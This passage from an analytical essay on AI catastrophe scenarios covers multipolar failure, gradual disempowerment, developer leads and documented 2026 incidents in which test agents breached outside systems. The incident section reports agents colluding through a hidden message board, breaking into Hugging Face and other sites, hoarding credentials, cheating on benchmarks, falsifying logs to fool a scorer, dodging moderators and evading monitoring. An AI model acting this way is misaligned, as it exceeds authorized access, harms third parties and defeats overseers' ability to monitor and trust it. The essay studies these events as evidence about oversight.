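The scenarios so far involve AIs that try to defeat people. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes catastrophes that can happen without such AIs. It focuses on processes that continue regardless of who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. It makes little difference who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

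In his main story, companies buy software that does the work of managers. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, and eventually form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. People receive cheap goods and generous severance pay, which makes it hard to show in court that the firms have harmed anyone. By the time everyone agrees that the firms do not serve human interests, their factories are too well defended and too necessary to close. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

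Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators trying harder to keep up. In the second retelling, countries with loose rules boom, and strict ones relax their rules or become insignificant. Both versions end the same way as the original because the pressure to produce more remains. He concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI or one company may not be enough, and that societies may have to reduce the competitive pressure.

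A much faster version takes less than two years. A company releases software for building organizations that trade and make contracts without human managers. After 30 days there are five such organizations, and after 150 days they have arrangements with almost every major company. They give away houses, food and cars, which weakens any opposition. At the start of the second year they broker nuclear disarmament, sending armed drones to some of the leaders who hesitate. Three of the organizations then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and avoid a war by dividing the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Here too the rivals keep one another in check, but their agreement excludes people.

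Each factory in this version builds five more a day, so the number would grow sixfold daily and a single factory would become 13 billion in 13 days. Critch has the expansion last for months, which makes sense only if material shortages slow it greatly. Commitment probably comes around the time of the disarmament, when governments give up some of their last means of resistance. People start to run out of essentials months later.

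Critch also describes a "flash war", in which catastrophe could follow loss of control within minutes, even though no AI takes over or has goals of its own. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and promise total retaliation. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, and the war kills everyone. Keeping people in charge of the final decision does not help if they believe the false report.

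Readers reasonably objected that if each firm's AI in the production web really served its owners, it should warn them about the danger and work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to build factories. The story seems to depend on AIs that are misaligned in the ordinary way. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might tell its AI to consult it less often because other boards are doing the same, and each firm would drift further from what its owners want, even though all of them would prefer a general slowdown.

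Part of the disagreement is about how much a firm loses by looking after people. Suppose a firm that reinvests everything grows by 30% a year, and that spending on people reduces growth in proportion. After 50 years, the firm that reinvests everything is only 12% larger than one that spends 1% of its income on people, but more than ten times as large as one that spends 20%. In a very rich economy, keeping everyone alive might take less than 1% of income, and firms that spent this much would barely fall behind. Early in an automated economy, it could take much more. Critch's story therefore depends on firms ceasing to support people during the early period and never having a reason to start again.

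### How close the real developers are

The rivalry scenario assumes that three American developers are a month apart. Epoch AI found that 17 models held the top score on its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but many of the new leaders came from the company that was already ahead. OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led one after another for about five months in 2025, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A developer can therefore keep its lead much longer than any of its models does.

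The index is also too coarse to detect a lead of one month. Epoch AI's trend is 14 points a year, or just over one point a month, while the uncertainty range for a leading model can span more than 11 points. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or about a week of progress, although GPT-5.5 Pro had come out 47 days earlier.

The leaders were still close in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of each other. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174. Globaia reports the same figure from Epoch's index for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra had led with 167 in September. Scores usually take six months to rise seven points, so one release can briefly put a company well over a month ahead, though Epoch's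 periodic recalculations can move scores by a few points.

Other developers are further back. Epoch AI calculated that between January and May 2026, the best downloadable models were about four months behind the leading closed ones, or six months on a stricter test. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This fits the lag of "over six months" that the scenario gives DeepCent. In the scenario, theft closes that gap, and when Agent-4 publishes its weights, any country with enough chips can immediately run a leading model.

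All these figures describe released models, but a struggle for control would depend on the models companies have internally. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. In November, OpenAI restricted its strongest cybersecurity model to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

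Release dates can hide a lead or create the appearance of one. If one company finishes a model in January and another in May, and both release in June, the public doesn't see that the first was four months ahead. If both finish in January but one delays its release by three months for safety tests, it appears to be three months behind. Companies may also hold a model back until a competitor releases one, which would make launches cluster as they did in November even if the companies had completed the research at different times.

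Internal leads could also start to matter more without getting longer, since the earlier lead-time formula makes the same lead worth more when capability doubles faster. If one company's unreleased AI had begun to speed up its research, its competitors might still look level with it for months. The index would also leave out differences in computing power, which determine how many copies of a model a company can run and give Elara-3 its advantage in the story.

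According to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published some of the company's internal training curves in November and asked other companies to adopt a common measure of how well their models predict text. Such a measure could reveal a widening gap between companies before any release did, if they reported it honestly and included their unreleased models.

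## Gradual disempowerment: loss of control over decades

In Critch's production web, competition between automated firms ruins people's living conditions even though no AI intends it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this idea to governments and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if AI improves only in small steps and most systems do what their users ask. Of the accounts of losing control to AI, theirs most resembles the ice sheets, because people may lose the ability to change course long before the worst harm.

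Kulveit and colleagues give no dates, but they quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He thought the loss of control would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. The process is gradual in that nobody suddenly seizes power, but it might still take only ten or twenty years.

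### Why institutions have served people

Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is partly because people deliberately control these systems, through votes, strikes and boycotts, but more because the systems cannot work without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every modern society has had it.

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy coffee because they earn money doing work that others need. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, the money goes to the AI's owners, or to AI systems that control their own funds, and firms have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. When earlier machines took over single tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, workers moved on to other tasks,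 but AI may be able to take over those too.

Firms would find it hard to avoid replacing workers with AI. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must follow wage and safety rules for people that don't apply to software, and a firm that insists on human approval makes decisions more slowly than its rivals. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, so fewer could take the work back later.

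States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues trace mass education and wider political rights partly to governments' need for skilled workers and motivated armies. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens less, and can keep the loyalty of elites and the army without giving anyone else much say. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Human police and soldiers also sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and automating them would remove that protection.

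The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Other established democracies might also stay democratic if AI came to supply most of their revenue. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers and soldiers, so its success doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its citizens at all.

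The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always spread through people, so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them. Once AI systems write and select much of what circulates, a harmful idea could survive without human followers. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and it spread partly because people enjoyed writing about it. It is evidence that a pattern of behaviour can pass between AI systems, but it doesn't show that a culture can survive without people.

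### How decline in one area weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government's payments instead of funding it, so the government would gain power over them just as it lost its main reasons to listen to them. Asking the state to protect people from manipulative AI content would similarly give officials more control over what people read. Giving voters more power over the state helps only if AI-made culture has not already shaped what they want.

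Harmful influence can spread in the same ways. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape regulation and public attitudes, and AI companies already have reasons to oppose some rules. Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people for long. The English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, though many aristocrats stayed rich.

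The aristocrats' fate resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but control a shrinking share of resources. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive all income today, and their income then grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 30 years, their income is 81% higher but makes up about a tenth of the total. Suppose also that people today spend 20% of their income on things that AI companies also want, such as land and energy, and that the prices of these things rise as fast as the economy grows. After about 21 years, buying the same amounts would take all of people's income.

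Their income would have risen every year until then. A government could prevent the outcome by reserving land and power for people, much as governments now protect national parks, but it would have to refuse increasingly large offers for both.

### Whether anyone could recognize commitment

| Date | In gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|
| First credible warning | Already past, in theoretical work such as the 2025 paper |
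| Commitment | Unknown; at the latest, when states can no longer run essential services and security forces without AI |
| First unmistakable harm | Possibly decades later, when people in a rich economy cannot afford necessities |
| Completed catastrophe | People have permanently lost their influence, and may die out |

Kulveit and colleagues treat the point at which disempowerment becomes irreversible as an open research question. They suggest tracking labour's share of income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These measures could show that people are losing influence, but a steady decline would not show when the loss had become irreversible.

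Wages could be a misleading indicator. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete, so a government tracking wages would see encouraging figures until quite late.

A more direct test would be to practise doing without AI. Once a year, a tax office or power company could switch off its AI systems for a week and record how much of the work its staff managed. If the result fell every year, officials would know that they were losing the ability to reverse course. The drill would measure ability but not willingness. A country that could still manage without AI might never choose to, because rivals that kept using it would grow richer and better armed. As in Kokotajlo's examples, the effective date could therefore come well before the strict one.

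Job losses would probably come before either date, so the interval is negative if they count as unmistakable harm. But people could blame them on a recession or ordinary technological change, which makes them weak evidence of a permanent loss of control.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides AI catastrophes by their causes. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes extinction or irreversible decline through an abrupt, large-scale event. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

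Her figure shows the two paths as lines on a graph. The decisive line shows a sudden event with rapid, irreversible effects. The accumulative line zigzags because society partly recovers from some disruptions, but society becomes more fragile overall and eventually crosses critical thresholds. The time axis has no units, so the figure doesn't show whether either path takes months or decades.

Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative path to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor may together change the climate irreversibly. The comparison fits how the danger builds better than how it ends, because an ice sheet past its tipping point takes centuries or millennia to disappear, while her accumulative scenario ends in a fairly quick collapse.

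That scenario takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake content has destroyed trust in public information. AI-driven cyberattacks then cut power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

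This is close to Christiano's correlated failure, with years of visible trouble and a sudden end. The point of commitment is again hard to date. If a shock large enough to break a fragile society has a 5% chance of happening each year, the average wait is 20 years. During that time people could still repair power grids and rebuild trust, so by the strict definition they would not yet be committed, though they might have only days once the shock came.

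Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Covid is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think the world could not recover.

The length of the interval between commitment and catastrophe also depends little on which of the two hypotheses a scenario fits. The race ending of *AI 2027* is a decisive case because a single misaligned AI causes the catastrophe, yet about 30 months pass between commitment and the killing. An accumulative catastrophe may build up for decades and still have almost no interval.

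### An objection from sociology

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for describing a society that slides towards disaster with little resistance. He argues that they include only feedback loops that make the danger worse, and leave out how people would interpret what was happening, organize and fight back. He also thinks they assume that AI will spread in roughly the same way everywhere. The European Union, with its strong labour protections, and China, with its control over companies, may follow very different paths from the United States.

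His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more such resistance because AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organizing. But people whose income depends on AI companies might form a bloc to defend them.

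He calls his main idea the social singularity. This is the point at which people expect a technological breakthrough so strongly that they redirect the development or regulation of AI, perhaps before the breakthrough happens. People could then prevent runaway AI because they had predicted it.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and stronger democracy, explain why such measures might fail, and think people can still intervene. But they say little about open revolt, except to suggest that AI would help governments predict and stop it. Jedlička is right that a gradual decline would probably involve far more conflict than they describe.

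His examples are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. Screenwriters could pressure studios because the studios still needed their scripts, and AI might remove that kind of leverage. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while employers and governments still depend on the protesters.

Early conflict would at least make the danger more visible, but Jedlička does not claim that it would end well. A failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and he warns against assuming that societies will escape this danger because they have escaped earlier ones.

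### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also expect change to take decades, but they are much more hopeful about the result. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They add in a later guide that "normal" does not mean harmless or predictable, and that social effects such as delusions linked to chatbot use surprised most observers.

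They expect AI to spread in four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Progress in research does little to speed up the last stage. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. The earlier stages have limits too. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, which developers have to test in real traffic to learn from their failures, though people may not want to be the test subjects.

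Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. An AI might be able to plan a brilliant investment, but it cannot make one unless a bank gives it access to money. Such limits lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They believe people can control AI through such limits without first solving alignment, and that such control does not look especially hard to achieve.

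They differ most on this point from Kulveit and colleagues, who would agree that people decide how much power to give AI but think competition will push people into giving it more and more. The distinction between capability and power shows how people could stay in control, but not that they will keep refusing to hand control over when refusing means losing money or security.

An AI could also gain power by persuading people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and made a similar prediction about forecasting elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution had no particular reason to bring people to the limit of such abilities. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on tools than on biology,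 and that people can use AI as a tool too. That answer is more convincing for trained persuaders than for the people they try to persuade, who may not have AI's help.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could control it without aligning it.

### The evidence on adoption

Economic figures so far fit slow adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market. He notes that economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

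Individuals can also be slow to adopt AI. According to the guide, hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason through a problem before answering, nearly a year after their release. Use then rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically. Part of the delay therefore came from an awkward product, which the developer could fix with one update, whereas laws and organizations are harder to change.

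Counting the firms that use AI is not enough to tell how long adoption takes. If 20% of firms used it and the share rose by six percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in ten years. It would take a little over seven if adoption followed an S-shaped curve, as it often does with new technologies. That is faster than "decades", but a firm counts as using AI whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or the whole business depends on it.

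*AI 2027* also forecasts slow adoption until AI can do practically everything a person can, so evidence from before that point fits both views.

Slow adoption by ordinary firms also offers limited protection against the faster scenarios. AI developers use their own systems much more heavily than other companies, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out in the same essay that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt anything.

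### Where the two camps agree

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists what Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the *AI 2027* team agree on. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do almost everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that things would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

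All of them thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. None of them would be very surprised if, by the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that today's AIs should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

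The group expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science on its own. But they also thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think such scores would show that AI could replace people at work, because a test of programming problems leaves out much of a software engineer's job. The *AI 2027* team agrees that there is a gap between test scores and real work but thinks it is smaller, and treats some of the tests as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

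Narayanan and Kapoor would not be very worried by a sudden breakthrough, because they say that effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. They expect people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think an AI would need long experience of the real world to become strong AGI, while *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will produce strong AGI much sooner. The two sides also disagree about safety after that point, since *AI 2027* predicts that other forms of control will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

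### Would people correct a slow harm?

The slow spread of AI would not by itself ensure that people see the harm and correct it, and several writers who expect slow harm doubt that correction will follow.

| | Is the harm slow? | Would people see it in time? | Would they correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Yes | Only partly, because prosperity may hide it | Not without a major effort |
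| Kasirzadeh | Slow build-up, then a sudden collapse | They would see the separate harms more easily than the combined danger | Less and less, as society becomes fragile |
| Jedlička | Possibly, for long periods | Yes, and perhaps before it happens | Uncertain, because conflict could end either way |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes for the economy, but attacks could be fast | Mostly | Yes, if governments prepare |

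Kulveit and colleagues accept only the first claim, and they doubt that the harm would be fully visible. Kasirzadeh accepts it for the build-up, and so does Christiano in the first part of *What failure looks like*, where people notice that their measures are failing but eventually cannot fix them. Yampolskiy's patient AI does slow harm too, but it also tries to prevent correction.

Climate change is also slow and visible, but warming has continued, mainly because cutting emissions is expensive and each country gains by leaving the cost to others. Gradual disempowerment would create the same difficulty. Unlike emissions, which do not take away anyone's vote or job, AI might also weaken the institutions people would use to respond.

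Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to accepting both claims, but only conditionally. They describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. Their preferred remedy is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This means paying experts to find software flaws, protecting hospitals and power grids, and checking orders for synthetic DNA. They warn in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that none of this happens automatically and that the transition will not be smooth by default.

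Kapoor and Narayanan also criticize the American government's record. Both camps want AI companies to be open about their safety measures and to accept independent audits, but Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action on either when they wrote the essay. Resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they do not think the federal government is good at this. If it fails to prepare, they expect it will have to restrict access to AI instead, which they consider more burdensome and less effective.

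## The 2026 agent incidents: how long unauthorized actions went unnoticed

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience depends on people noticing harm in time to limit it. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into computer systems that their developers had not authorized them to use, and these incidents show how long such actions can go unnoticed. Each incident has four dates: when the agents acted, when someone discovered it, when the developer recognized the agents as its own, and when the public found out.

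### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. The test measured how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, so OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and tried, unsuccessfully, to cut the agents off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also copied some private data and four private code repositories.

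Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion within about two days, and Dubach reports that the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that AI agents ran from start to finish, but the company did not yet know whose model the agents used. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

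OpenAI discovered its own role because its agents were also attacking OpenAI. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face might have identified the source even if OpenAI's tool had flagged nothing, since its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

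People could still stop these agents, so the harm came well before any permanent loss of control. But OpenAI took nine days to shut down the family of models mainly responsible, even though they ran on its own computers and nothing in its report suggests that they resisted. Its staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything running on those models, then found another version running on 29 July.

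### Earlier signs at OpenAI

The agents' behaviour began two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent left a note on a shared server asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May agents used the same server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a security test in which agents were using the server as a message board, and decided the test did not need to stop.

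The agents' activity then overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. Investigators found the next day that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The investigators rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July failure did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although the other team had seen it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. The first containment measures came on 20 July, 55 days after the first internet access, and for nearly all of that time someone at OpenAI knew about part of the problem.

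OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But when OpenAI reviewed the incident, it used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, it should be expected to do well on this case. More alerts would also have helped little if staff had treated them like the one on 27 June. A new rule addresses that problem more directly by expecting staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

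### What the agents wanted

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

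The agents apparently wanted to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to get correct answers by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

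Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. This is a small real example of Bostrom's claim that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps. Some agents also recognized in their reasoning that they were going beyond their instructions, and carried on. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The investigators did not report a long-term plan to escape human control.

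None of the agents alerted a human, according to a letter to OpenAI from Rep. Casar's office. This is relevant to the earlier argument that a plot among AIs is risky because any of them might report it. If each of the 700 attackers had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so is

0.99^700 ≈ 0.1%

The independence assumption is wrong here because the attackers ran on only two models and influenced one another through the message board. But this dependence also makes copies of the same model poor guards against each other.

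At least 20% of the agents studied were interested in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, so investigators could read why they had acted. This behaviour is much closer to Goertzel's clumsy early stumble than to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

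The independent evidence is stronger on the agents' motives than on how long their actions went unnoticed. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focused mainly on 7 to 13 July, and did not examine how the company had responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. Most of the dates from May and June come from OpenAI's own account.

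### Longer delays in other cases

DseWiki, a German website for software developers, had a similar problem starting in May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* says that agents linked to OpenAI used the site to exchange information, and that outside researchers spotted them in August. Moderators had begun deleting the agents' pages in June, and Fortune (2026) reports that one agent responded by directing the others to a backup page.

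The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. If so, the company knew roughly three months before the public did, but the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI said in September that it could not respond to a report it had not yet seen. Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) asked in a letter when the company had learned of such cases and why it had not disclosed them.

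On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found among the files.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Google also confirmed an incident from a test in May.

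| Case | Agents acted | Someone noticed | Developer recognized its role | Public learned | Delay before the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| OpenAI's earlier breakouts | From 26 May | Late May | Late May by one team; full extent after 20 July | August | 2–3 months |
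| German wiki | From May | June, by moderators | June, if the researchers are right | September | About 4 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | August | September, after OpenAI told the government on 10 September | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Google's test | May | By September | By September | September | About 4 months |

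The attack on Hugging Face became public much faster than the other incidents, probably because it did obvious damage to a company with good monitoring. It was also the only incident that the victim was first to disclose. Most of the others became public only when a developer or outside researchers reported them.

A larger set of incidents also suggests that delays of months are common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a list of 59 public incidents compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

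Some of this delay is reasonable, because a company may need to repair a security flaw before it tells potential attackers about it. But AI keeps improving in the meantime. If capability doubles every four months, the leading systems become

2^(70/122) ≈ 1.5

times as capable in 70 days. People would be learning about the faults of one generation while companies were already testing a more capable one.

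### Incidents that nobody has found

The 70-day median probably understates the usual delay, because the slowest disclosures have not happened yet. Manifold's list ended on 30 October, so it could include an incident from 1 September only if someone disclosed it within 59 days. The list also omits incidents that nobody ever notices.

The number of known victims of OpenAI's agents rose quickly once people looked for them. In August Fortune (2026) listed Hugging Face and four unnamed services. In September Satter and Seetharaman reported that a group of outside researchers had found credible signs of agent activity on 23 more sites. One of the researchers, Sydney Von Arx, said, "We have no idea how much is out there." By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*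 (2026).

Biologists have a way of estimating how many animals they have missed, which could be used here. If two people search independently, find n₁ and n₂ sites, and have m of them in common, the total is roughly

n₁ × n₂ / m

Another searcher told Satter and Seetharaman that he had found traces on at least 10 sites. If five of these were also on the list of 23, the estimated total would be 46 sites, and if only two were, it would be 115. The method assumes every site is equally easy to find. Sites where agents left few traces would be missing from both lists, and the true total would be higher.

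The main reason not to apply these delays to a hostile AI is that the agents of 2026 left thousands of messages, wrote down their reasons and crashed a server. An AI trying to avoid notice would do none of this if it could help it. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

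Blumenthal's letter says OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than earlier models and more likely to try to evade monitoring. If so, future unauthorized actions will probably go unnoticed for longer than those in 2026 did.

### Soares's doubts about warnings

Earlier discovery helps only if people act on what they discover. Soares argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that they mostly would not. His evidence was that governments did not ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, even after the Covid pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. He thought the pandemic should have led to a ban whether or not such research had caused it. He expected action on AI to be harder because the commercial interests behind it are much stronger.

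The comparison is imperfect because people disagreed about where the virus came from, so many did not see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. The cause of the Hugging Face attack is not in dispute. OpenAI itself calls the attack a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, describes it as a major one that might be the last. The attack also did far less harm than a pandemic, so the response to it tests how people react to a clear but mild warning.

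### What companies did

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after the attack and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It did this partly because of the attack and partly because it was worried about the hacking abilities of Astra, its next model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said the new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, just over six weeks after admitting its role in the attack.

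Anthropic also stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 20 September another OpenAI model got limited internet access during training, this time through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and used other agents to look for ways out of its test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after making repairs, but did not announce this until 23 October.

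OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a finished product is expensive, and this decision is the strongest evidence from 2026 that a company will sometimes act on a warning even when doing so sets it back in the race.

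The pauses themselves had little effect on the pace of AI. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days. At the recent trend of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a complete halt for that long would have cost

14 × 25 / 365 ≈ 1 point

That is too small a change for the index to show reliably. The pauses were also only partial, and they did not stop competitors.

### What governments did

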